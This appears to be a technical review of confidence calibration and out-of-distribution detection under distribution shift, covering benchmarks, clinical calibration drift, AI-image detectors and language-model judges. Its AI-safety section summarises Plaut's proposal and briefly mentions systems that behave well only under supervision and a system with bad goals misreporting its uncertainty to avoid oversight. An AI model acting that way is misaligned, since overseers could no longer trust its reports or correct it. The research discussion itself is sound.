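Density-aware calibration improved nearly every calibrator on corrupted images. On natural shifts, it substantially reduced calibration error for breast density, increased it for tissue slides with some calibrators, and had little effect on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays. When both methods used textures, the energy method's advantage over plain temperature scaling on corrupted CIFAR images also did not carry over to natural shifts.

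The comparison itself partly explains this. Energy-based scaling had beaten calibrators that did not use unrelated images, and on ImageNet those images accounted for all of its advantage. Density-aware calibration did not benefit from such a difference in data. But even on corrupted images, its benefit depended on which calibrator it was combined with. When Kim and Kwon added it to energy-based scaling, ECE fell from 11.9% to 9.0% on CIFAR-100 but rose from 6.0% to 7.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.0% to 5.7% on ImageNet.

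The signals may also be less informative under natural shift. As Kim and Kwon corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, energy moved steadily away from its usual range while accuracy fell, so energy was a good indicator of how much correction was needed. A clear photograph of an unfamiliar breed might leave the signals in their usual range even when the prediction is wrong. Su and colleagues found that such images lower confidence less than corruption that causes the same loss of accuracy. If energy and distance behave in the same way, calibrators that use them would correct too little on Living17 and Entity30. A new scanner could lead them to correct too much, by moving every image away from the training data without making the classifier much less accurate.

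Class frequencies also changed on four of the eight tasks, unlike in the corruption tests. Density-aware calibration and energy-based scaling, like LaSCal, never change the predicted class, so they cannot fully correct for this shift. A method that performs well on corrupted images may therefore leave some of the resulting error uncorrected at a hospital where the disease is rarer.

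## Recalibration and out-of-distribution failure

The calibrators described so far correct a classifier's confidence in its own classes. A deployed classifier may also receive an input that belongs to none of those classes, such as an image of a retinal disease missing from its training data.

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of source photographs and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9. A clinic runs it on 1,000 new photographs. Of these, 900 show a condition the classifier covers, and it is right on 720 of them, or 80%. The other 100 show a disease it doesn't cover, so all of those predictions are wrong.

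| Failure | At the clinic | What recalibration can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong confidence on known classes | Confidence 0.9, accuracy 80% | Lower the confidence to 0.8 |
| Lower accuracy on known classes | 80% instead of 90% | Recover accuracy only if changed class frequencies explain the loss |
| Inputs from no known class | 100 wrong predictions | Lower the confidence, but never supply the right label |

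A calibrator that matched average confidence to accuracy over all 1,000 photographs would return 0.72. Staff who relied on that figure would correctly expect 280 mistakes. But 0.72 is too low for the known conditions, where 80% of predictions are right, and far too high for the unknown disease, where none are.

Temperature scaling would not correct any of the 280 mistakes. The log-ratio correction could recover some accuracy if class frequencies had changed, but neither method can restore detail lost to blur in a photograph.

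Softmax probabilities sum to 1 over the known classes, so the classifier can't assign any probability to an unknown class, such as a disease missing from its training data. A two-class classifier therefore never gives a confidence below 0.5, whatever the image shows. Most researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) only for inputs from unknown classes, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out, although some also apply it to inputs from known classes that look different from the training data.

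### Detection scores from logits

An operator can try to catch unknown objects before anyone acts on their labels. A detection score gives each input a number, and the operator rejects inputs on the wrong side of a threshold. Three common scores need only the logits:

- Maximum probability is the confidence itself. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced it as a detection score, after finding that it tends to be higher for correct predictions than for mistakes or unfamiliar inputs.
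- Maximum logit is the largest logit before softmax.
- Energy is $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, the quantity that Kim and Kwon used to set a temperature. Lower energy suggests a more familiar input.

Because energy depends on the overall level of the logits, two inputs can have the same probabilities but very different energies:

| Logits | Probabilities | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
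| (10, 0, 0) | 0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 10 | 10.0001 | −10.0001 |
| (2, −8, −8) | 0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 2 | 2.0001 | −2.0001 |

If two inputs have the same softmax probabilities but different logits, neither maximum probability nor any calibrator that uses only probabilities can separate them. Their energies, defined as the negative log-sum-exp of the logits, do differ. If familiar inputs usually have energies near −10, a threshold of −5 would reject an input with a higher energy than that, even if its probabilities matched those of a familiar input. Maximum probability, maximum logit and energy are closely related, because the maximum logit equals the log-sum-exp plus the logarithm of the maximum probability.

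All three miss some information in the network, because any part of the hidden features that the last layer's weights map to zero has no effect on the logits. *CORE* (2026) explains that a score based on logits therefore cannot detect an unfamiliar image that produces confident logits, even if its features look unusual in other ways.

Temperature scaling does little for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. With two classes, it cannot change which inputs have the lowest confidence. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) notes that it can with more classes. For example, at a temperature of 1, logits of (2, 0, 0) give a confidence of 0.79 and logits of (1, 0, −10) give 0.73. At a temperature of 2, the confidences are 0.58 and 0.62, so the first input now has the lower confidence.

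Such reversals seem to matter little in practice. In *RankOOD* (2025), temperature scaling made no difference to how well maximum probability detected unknown objects that resembled the known classes, and changed detection of less similar ones by 1.4 percentage points. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) also found that training a network to be better calibrated on known classes did not help it detect unfamiliar inputs.

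### Why training does not fix the level

For an input with true class $y$, log loss (cross-entropy) is

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Adding 8 to every logit doesn't change the cross-entropy loss, because it lowers the negative logit of the correct class by 8 and raises the log-sum-exp of the logits by 8. If the first class is correct, the logits (10, 0, 0) and (2, −8, −8) both have a loss of about 0.00009, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor either.

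The gradient leads to the same conclusion. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the true class and $p_k$ for every other class. These derivatives sum to zero, so training raises some logits and lowers others but never pushes them all in the same direction.

Energy can still be informative because training indirectly constrains the level. Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Since the loss does not push the logits up or down together, weight decay tends to bring their average close to zero. Log-sum-exp then mostly measures how far apart the logits are. It is 1.1 for three logits of 0 and 6.7 for (6.7, −3.3, −3.3), which gives nearly the same probabilities as the logits in the table.

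Energy will detect unfamiliar inputs if they spread the logits less than familiar ones do. The loss does not guarantee a smaller spread, and the spread depends on how the network was trained, so whether energy helps has to be tested empirically.

### Current benchmark results

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark for detection scores, divides unfamiliar images into near-OOD, which resemble the known classes, and far-OOD, which differ more (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). The usual measure is the AUC, which here is the probability that a score ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.

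*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) compared 15 existing scores on four networks trained on ImageNet, two convolutional (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). The table shows the AUC in percent, averaged over the near and far groups. GEN is a form of entropy that uses only the softmax probabilities.

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
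| Maximum probability | 80.6 | 87.1 | 79.8 | 81.5 |
| Maximum logit | 83.0 | 91.9 | 75.9 | 80.2 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 92.1 | 70.7 | 77.3 |
| GEN | 83.3 | 92.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 |

Energy beat maximum probability on both convolutional networks but was clearly worse on both transformers. On ViT-B/16, an energy threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar images would also have rejected 89% of the familiar ones, compared with 67% for maximum probability. GEN did best of the four scores on every network, although it does not use the level of the logits. An operator who has stored only probabilities can therefore still use GEN.

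Training also matters, so architecture may not be the whole explanation. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 out-of-distribution detection scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways. No score was best for every version. Training methods that raised accuracy above that of the original ResNet-50 tended to make detection slightly worse. Some of them, such as blending training images, narrowed the range of the maximum logit, so its values for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped more.

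Krumpl and colleagues also checked whether the scores detect unknown objects or only mistakes. The table compares the AUC, in percent, of maximum probability and two scores based on hidden features. KNN is the distance to the nearest training examples, and GRAM uses statistics from many layers.

| Score | Mistakes against correct predictions | Unknown objects against correct predictions | Unknown objects against mistakes |
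|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| KNN | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

Maximum probability detected both mistakes and unknown objects but often failed to distinguish them. GRAM separated unknown objects from everything else but was no better than guessing at detecting mistakes. *VOLTA* (2026) reports earlier evidence that many scores that improve on maximum probability for unfamiliar inputs are worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones. A clinic can accept confusion between mistakes and unknown objects if it sends every doubtful case to a doctor, but not if it wants to discover new diseases.

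Near-OOD images are hard to detect even for methods that use more than logits. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a model trained on images and text, had an AUC of 96.7% on photographs of textures but 84.2% on NINCO, whose objects are closer to the ImageNet classes. Changes in viewing conditions can be even harder to detect. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026), a robotics study, maximum probability and entropy had average AUCs of at most 54.3% for detecting shifted inputs.

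### Confidence far from the training data

A theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) suggests that these scores should fail on inputs far from the training data. The theorem applies to networks that use ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Many image classifiers use them. The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

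As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one region, because there are finitely many. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, and the logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin. Hein and colleagues prove that the confidence approaches 1 for almost every $x$, provided that no two logits have the same gradient with respect to the input in any region. An ordinary trained network would be very unlikely to violate this condition.

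Suppose the two logits of a classifier far from the data are $0.5\alpha$ and $0.3\alpha$. The gap is $0.2\alpha$, so the confidence is 0.88 when $\alpha$ is 10 and 0.99995 when $\alpha$ is 50. With a temperature of 5, the confidence still reaches 0.99995, but only when $\alpha$ is 250. Energy would also be misleading, because the log-sum-exp grows with the larger logit and the input would look increasingly familiar unless the operator also rejected unusually low energies.

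Preventing confidence from growing far from the training data requires a different network or different training. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise images, which also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose logit provably exceeds those of the original classes far from the data. An operator with a frozen classifier cannot use either method.

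Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs became less like the training data, a network's outputs usually drifted towards a constant. This constant was close to the one that would minimise the average training loss if the network gave the same output for every input. For a classifier trained with log loss, the best constant output is the class frequencies in the training data, so a network trained on ten equally common classes drifts towards a probability of 0.1 for each.

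Kang and colleagues tested this on image and text datasets, using convolutional networks and transformers and three different losses. For each shifted dataset, they trained a separate classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs generally were to the constant answer.

They also traced the cause through the layers. A trained layer responds strongly to a limited set of directions in its input, which familiar images tend to match. Unfamiliar images match these directions less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. The constants that each layer adds then largely determine the output, which ends up close to the class frequencies in the training data.

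The theorem of Hein and colleagues requires inputs that can grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues restrict their theory to inputs of bounded size. Pixels have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to photographs. It is more relevant to measurements with no upper bound, such as a laboratory value that someone enters in the wrong unit. The drift that Kang and colleagues describe is a tendency in high-dimensional data such as photographs and text, and nobody has proved that it holds for every unfamiliar input.

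Kang and colleagues report exceptions. Digits altered to fool a network moved its outputs away from the constant answer. Random black and white pixels did the same to a network that estimated age from faces, perhaps because it responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles.

The drift toward a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee calibration. As images become less familiar, confidence can fall more slowly than accuracy, as it did for the new kinds of object that Su and colleagues tested. The constant answer is also cautious only if the training classes are reasonably balanced. If 99% of the training patients were healthy, a network that drifted all the way to the training frequencies would classify an unrecognisable scan as healthy with 0.99 confidence.

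Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict rewards instead of classes so that the constant answer would be safe. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer scored 0. With ten equally common classes, a label chosen without seeing the image earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so declining is better. As the images became less familiar, these networks declined more often and increasingly outperformed ordinary classifiers.

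The ordinary classifiers in this comparison could not decline to answer. With these rewards, answering is better than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds 80%, so an operator could reject any prediction with a calibrated confidence below 0.8. Kang and colleagues tested this rule only with temperatures fitted on labelled data from the shifted population, so it is unclear how much better reward prediction would be than the same threshold with a temperature fitted on source data.

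### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Drift in a network's outputs helps detect unfamiliar inputs only if those inputs make the network uncertain. In the position paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no reason to expect this of a network trained only on known classes. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate them. If an aeroplane happens to share some of those features with cats or dogs, the classifier may confidently label it as one of them.

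According to Li and colleagues, scores based on logits measure uncertainty about which known label is right, but detecting out-of-distribution inputs requires the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Either can be high when the other is low. A photograph of a desk and a chair is ordinary, but its label is uncertain because it contains both objects. If the classifier has no label for aeroplanes, a photograph of one is unfamiliar but may still get a confident label.

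The experiments found both high uncertainty on familiar images and low uncertainty on unfamiliar ones. ImageNet photographs with several valid labels had higher uncertainty than other ImageNet photographs, and scores based on logits separated them from unknown objects with an AUC of only about 60%. The scores did no better than chance at detecting images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

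Hidden features did not fully separate unknown objects from known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and a score based on distance between features detected the dogs with an AUC of 53.7%. A linear classifier on the features of a very large network pretrained on internet images had an error (one minus the AUC) of over 5%, even though it was trained on labelled examples of both ImageNet and unknown objects.

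Li and colleagues call this remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because their reference classifier was linear, and a nonlinear one might separate the same features better. The gap between that reference and real detectors is more serious. Real detectors are built without examples of the unknown objects, so there is no way to tell which features they should use. The best features for detecting one set of unknown objects worked poorly for others.

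The usual remedies have related weaknesses. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the unknown objects resembled its training examples. Training the network to be uncertain on unrelated images improved detection on most sets of unknown objects but reduced accuracy by over 10% on known classes that looked different. Fitting a temperature with photographs of textures, as Roschewitz and colleagues did, avoids this loss because the network stays frozen, but also lowers confidence on familiar images.

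Some failures come from the benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose supposedly unknown objects included a class from the training data. A detector had an AUC of 0.326 on it, worse than guessing, but correcting the procedure raised the AUC to 0.911. The paper presents this result as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument. A poor result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that detection is impossible, but the correction does not solve the aeroplane problem.

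Another reply is to redefine OOD inputs as those to which a model cannot, or should not, generalise, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* suggests. This definition affects how to interpret a result from Li and colleagues, who trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that tests based on its uncertainty scores accepted over 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so the model might have answered many of those examples correctly, in which case rejecting them would have been a mistake.

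Under this definition, uncertainty about the label is relevant, and a score that rejects ambiguous photographs may be useful, although it would still accept a confidently misclassified aeroplane. Li and colleagues likewise advise deciding first whether a system should handle a shift or report it. A system should usually handle the shift when photographs come from a new hospital.

### Calibration in several populations

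Data from several hospitals can show whether a classifier is likely to handle the shift to a new one. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, give the example of patients to whom a classifier assigns a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the classifier may be relying on a spurious feature, one whose meaning differs between hospitals, such as the marks technicians put on X-rays. They prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier calibrated at enough different hospitals cannot use spurious features.

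An example with one spurious feature shows why. Suppose half the patients at every hospital are ill, and the logit is $a$ times a stable feature plus $b$ times a spurious one. Within each class, the two features are independent and normally distributed. At every hospital, the stable feature has within-class variance 1, and its class means differ by $\mu$. At hospital $i$, the spurious feature has within-class variance $v_i$, and its class means differ by $m_i$.

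The true log odds of illness are then the logit multiplied by a constant, the difference between the logit's class averages divided by its variance. This is the ratio $\kappa$ in Bahi's analysis. The classifier is calibrated at hospital $i$ only if the ratio is 1:

$$a\mu + b\,m_i = a^2 + b^2 v_i$$

Subtracting this equation for hospital $j$ from the one for hospital $i$ removes the stable feature:

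$$b\,(m_i - m_j) = b^2\,(v_i - v_j)$$

Either $b$ is zero or it equals $(m_i - m_j)/(v_i - v_j)$ for every pair of hospitals. The second option requires the points $(v_i, m_i)$ to lie on a straight line. Two hospitals may satisfy it by coincidence, but if the points for three hospitals do not lie on a line, $b$ must be zero. For $d$ spurious features, the theorem requires more than $2d$ hospitals that differ enough to rule out such coincidences. The classifier is then calibrated at every other hospital that fits the model.

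The theorem assumes linear classifiers, normally distributed features and unlimited data. It also assumes that disease is equally common at every hospital, which excludes label shift, and that only the spurious features change at a new hospital, so it does not cover unknown diseases. A classifier that gave every patient the disease frequency as their predicted risk would also be calibrated at every hospital, but it would be useless because it could not distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Wald and colleagues regard the theorem as motivation for their methods more than a full justification.

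Their experiments with real images gave some support. On tissue slides from a new hospital, a standard network was 66.7% accurate. Isotonic regression fitted on the other hospitals raised accuracy to 71.2%, which is possible because it can move the threshold between two classes. Fine-tuning the network's last layers with a penalty for miscalibration at each hospital raised accuracy to 75.8%. These figures are imprecise, because the original network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points over four training runs.

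Isotonic regression did equally well on the slides whether Wald and colleagues pooled the hospitals' data or minimised the error at the worst hospital, so the improvement did not depend on calibration at each hospital. The choice mattered more on satellite images from several regions, where accuracy in the worst new region was 32.6% without correction, 33.1% with pooled data, 37.2% when they minimised the worst regional error, and 44.2% with fine-tuning.

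Average ECE across several labelled sites may help an operator choose between frozen classifiers. Wald and colleagues trained 300 networks on coloured digits, with the link between colour and digit reversed in the test data. Average ECE on the training populations had a correlation of −0.92 with test accuracy. The shift was strong and artificial, so the relationship could be much weaker for shifts between hospitals.

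Wu, Cui and Liu (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, extend the idea from separate sites to overlapping groups. They prove that when the groups may depend on labels as well as inputs, calibration within every group is equivalent to a form of invariance that also addresses concept shift. Their method requires labelled data to correct a trained model's outputs.

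### Distribution shift and AI safety

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, UC Berkeley researcher Benjamin Plaut applies similar reasoning to AI safety in general. Plaut starts by observing that developers would presumably not release a system that behaved badly in training. If it behaves badly after release, the likely cause is some difference between training and deployment.

Plaut's examples of out-of-distribution failure include pneumonia classifiers that did worse at new hospitals and a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The argument also covers prompts designed to defeat a language model's safeguards, and systems that behave well only under supervision. In the last case, the shift is the removal of supervision.

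More training data cannot remove every such shift, because the world changes and some situations are ambiguous. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter and then finds a vase in the way. Its training leaves open whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so it lacks the information to decide, like the operator with identical logs from two clinics. Plaut therefore proposes training systems to recognise unfamiliar or uncertain situations and then ask for help or take a safe fallback action.

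Calibration affects how well a system that can ask before acting decides when to do so. Suppose a wrong action incurs a loss of 100 and a question incurs a loss of 1. The system should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 99%. If its confidence is 99.5% but it is right only 90% of the time, it will act without asking, with an average loss of 10 instead of 1. Recalibration could correct this if it still held in the new situation.

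Plaut grants several exceptions. Some problems already existed in training, but developers either missed them because they were rare or considered them acceptable. Several agents can cause harm together even if each behaves safely on its own, and privacy problems have little to do with distribution shift. Plaut also accepts that a system with bad goals could misreport its uncertainty to avoid supervision. The proposal is meant as part of training a system to have good goals, not as a way to catch one that has bad ones.

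An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows how hard it can be for an agent to recognise when to ask for help. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When Plaut's collaborators moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor when a detection score crossed a threshold.

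More elaborate detectors, including an ensemble, did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. Asking when the highest action probability was low worked better, as did asking with a fixed probability at every step, which makes a request more likely the longer a level lasts. Both methods had only moderate success. Asking with a fixed probability worked partly because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun; if it did, help would often arrive too late.

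## Evidence from classifiers in use

In a hospital, the patients, treatments, equipment and record-keeping can all change at once. Some studies of these changes follow a live system, whose outputs people see and act on, while others run old records in date order through a model that nobody used at the time.

### Calibration drift in hospital records

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained seven models, including regressions, a random forest and a neural network, on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals. The models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that some patients develop in hospital. They then tested the models on admissions from the next nine years without updating them.

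All seven models ranked patients about as well as before, with an AUC of roughly 0.75, but overestimated risk. The overestimate grew over the years for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

Part of the cause was that kidney injury became rarer. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, its incidence fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If nothing else had changed, the log-ratio correction would have multiplied the odds by 0.79, lowering a predicted risk of 20% to 16.5%. But the links between patients' characteristics and kidney injury also changed, and the seven models' calibration diverged when they did, so one correction for class frequency would not have suited them all.

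EuroSCORE, a statistical model that predicts death after heart surgery, is a clearer case of concept shift. The same paper describes records of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Over that period the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Giving more weight to old records that resembled the newer patients would have raised the expected mortality, even though actual mortality was falling.

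Neural networks do not always drift less than regressions. Davis (2017) found in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* that a penalised logistic regression for 30-day mortality drifted about as little as a random forest. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (2025) describes a study of hospital readmission in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated on later patients, while deep neural networks underestimated the risk for the patients most likely to be readmitted.

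The drift can be large when a network has little training data. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* (2025) used a transformer for tabular data, trained on only 210 cases. Its ECE was 0.058 in cross-validation and 0.353 on records from 2024. Isotonic regression then reduced the ECE to about zero, but it does this on almost any data used to fit it, so the result is probably a poor guide to calibration on later patients.

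### Four live clinical systems

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracks four live systems in one healthcare organisation over 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. The paper does not name the types of model, but it reports each system's calibration slope and intercept. These are the $a$ and $b$ that Platt scaling would fit to the log odds of the predictions, so a calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The table compares validation before release with the period after the sixth month of use.

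| System and what it predicts | AUC | Slope | Intercept | Delay before labels arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 0.82 to 0.78 | 1.01 to 0.71 | 0.02 to −0.36 | 1 to 3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 to 0.75 | 0.99 to 0.69 | 0.01 to −0.41 | 3 to 14 days |
| C: a diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 to 0.82 | 1.02 to 0.85 | −0.01 to −0.17 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D: a bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 to 0.79 | 1.03 to 0.89 | 0.00 to −0.19 | 7 to 30 days |

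Calibration deteriorated before ranking did, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed little. In the first six months, the AUC of systems A and B fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes dropped to 0.88 and 0.86, which means their predictions had become too extreme.

The meaning of the intercepts depends on how Kopanitsa estimated them, which is not reported. Analysts often hold the slope at 1 while estimating the intercept. If Kopanitsa did this, system A's intercept of −0.36 means that the true odds were about 70% of the stated odds on average. If Kopanitsa instead estimated the slope and intercept together, system A overestimated risks above about 22% and underestimated lower ones.

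Changed class frequencies cannot explain much of this. The sepsis rate among system B's patients stayed between 6.4% and 7.0%. Correcting for a change across that whole range would move the log odds by 0.10, but the intercept moved by 0.42.

Missing data is a more plausible cause. Systems A and B increasingly made predictions before recent vital signs or laboratory results had reached the record. In all four systems, the slope was lower when more inputs were missing, while changes in patient demographics had almost no association with the slope. This is weak evidence of a cause because there are only 18 to 24 monthly averages per system. If missing data is the cause, though, the hospital should fix the data flow before it adjusts any probabilities.

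Kopanitsa did not test whether recalibration would have helped. System D had the largest fall in AUC but the smallest change in slope. Recalibrating with an increasing function could not have restored its AUC, because such a function leaves the ranking of patients unchanged.

### Correcting or retraining

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* replayed lung-transplant records from 2010 to 2015 to find out how much updating a model needs. One strategy used a statistical test at each update to choose between leaving the model alone, changing its intercept, changing its intercept and slope, and refitting it entirely. The paper's counts show how often the test chose each option:

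| Time between updates | No change | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 months | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 year | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 years | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With quarterly updates, no more than a new intercept and slope was needed in 19 of 24 quarters. The refits in the other five may also have been unnecessary, because strategies that allowed refitting never did better than recalibrating every time. Refitting has to estimate more parameters from the same few patients.

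Other studies also found that changing only the intercept can be enough. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, applied a score to successive survey waves and found that changing the intercept was more reliable than refitting when the slope was stable and recent outcomes were few. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* updated models for COVID-19 patients whenever the average calibration error over the latest 2,000 patients exceeded 0.03. A new intercept worked almost as well as a new intercept and slope. In *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, a prostate cancer model needed only a new intercept, and refitting led to overfitting.

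Retraining is worthwhile when it can improve a model's ranking. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) replayed emergency visits from 2018 to 2023. A model trained on 2016 and 2017 had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 when the researchers retrained it every six months. Retraining every three months did not improve AUC further (0.892).

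*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) reports another replay, in which weekly retraining gave an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.052 for a model left unchanged. The unchanged model's calibration intercept had drifted to 0.32, so a new intercept alone might have removed much of its calibration error.

Most of the models for which a new intercept was enough are conventional clinical scores, so they provide only indirect evidence about neural networks, whose ranking of cases may worsen in other ways.

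### Detectors of AI-generated images

A shifted intercept can be most of the problem for detectors of AI-generated images. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on benchmark collections, not live traffic. Each detector gives an image one logit and classifies it as fake if the logit is above zero.

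Yang and colleagues suspect that detectors learn the visual traces left by the generators in their training data. Fakes from a newer generator lack some of these traces, so their logits are lower and many fall below zero. The detector may still separate them from real photographs, but at a lower threshold. Suppose real photographs have an average logit of −6 and the new fakes an average of −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of zero would miss 84% of the fakes, while a threshold of −3.5 would classify more than 99% of all images correctly.

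The correction subtracts one number, $\alpha$, from every logit. Yang and colleagues choose it in two ways, by default from 100 images:

- With labels, they draw a smooth curve through the logits of each class. They then pick the $\alpha$ that minimises the share of real images above it plus the share of fakes below it.
- Without labels, they look for the point around which the logits balance, which is simply their mean.

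In the example, the mean is −3.5 if half the images are fake. The table shows accuracy in percent for four detectors, averaged over eight image generators.

| Detector | No correction | $\alpha$ chosen with labels | $\alpha$ chosen without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 69.4 | 74.4 | 70.9 |
| Fusing | 76.2 | 90.2 | 80.9 |
| RINE | 81.8 | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| AIDE | 88.2 | 93.3 | 91.1 |

The label-free results depend heavily on the benchmark having equal numbers of real and fake images. If only 10% of the images in the example were fake, the mean logit would be −5.5, and the detector would classify 31% of real photographs as fake. A photo-sharing site does not know what share of its images are fake, so it would need some labels to use this method safely. The version with labels also gives both error rates equal weight, so it would flag too many real photographs as fake on a site with few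 fakes.

A single-number correction does not help when a detector cannot separate the classes. For fakes from the generator BigGAN, the label-free correction reduced CNNSpot's accuracy from 50% to 38%. It also made three of the nine detectors worse on Chameleon, a set of fakes that people had mistaken for real photographs. On that set, the logits of real and fake images overlapped heavily, and no detector exceeded 68% accuracy even when the correction used labels.

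Yang and colleagues justify the correction by assuming that every new fake is more likely under the new generator than under the old one, by the same factor. Because probabilities sum to 1, this factor can differ from 1 only if the new fakes cover just part of the range of the old ones. Taken strictly, the assumption therefore cannot describe fakes with unfamiliar traces. The support for the method comes from its results, which concern accuracy and do not establish that the corrected probabilities match observed frequencies.

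### Language models as judges

To recalibrate a language-model judge from its logits, an operator needs the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, such as "yes" and "no". Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read these probabilities. With a commercial model, access depends on what the provider returns for that version, so the operator has to check before choosing a method.

Afrin and Shihab avoided the problem in their September 2026 audit by asking each judge to write its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. They applied calibrators to the log odds of that number. A stated confidence of 1 has infinite log odds, so they capped it at 0.999999, which has log odds of 13.8. Dividing those log odds by a temperature of 10 lowers the confidence to 0.80.

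The audit tested 13 judges on benchmark questions from eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarising, with 40 questions in each. Two small language models wrote the answers. In each transfer, a calibrator was fitted on one task and tested on another. Calibrators fitted on old tasks did worse on average than a temperature fitted on 16 labels from the new task, and the audit gives some reasons why.

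Importance weighting made no difference to the calibrator because the tasks barely overlapped. The discriminator could distinguish the questions of one task from those of another almost perfectly, and after Afrin and Shihab capped the largest weights, nearly all the weights were equal. The same code worked correctly in a constructed test with real overlap. Correcting for class frequencies with EM worsened the Brier score in 49% of transfers, so the difference between tasks was not label shift either.

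Fitting one temperature to pooled labels from all the other tasks worked nearly as well on average as using 16 new labels. Pooling reduced the Brier score by 0.163, compared with 0.171 for the new labels, but it did harm in 17% of transfers, compared with 9% for the new labels.

Platt scaling fitted on labels from another task helped better judges less. For four larger judges, it worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount. The Claude result comes from a single judge, so the trend is only suggestive.

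How much a judge's accuracy differed between tasks was only weakly correlated with the effect of Platt scaling, so operators probably can't use it to predict trouble. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 for answers from the other model.

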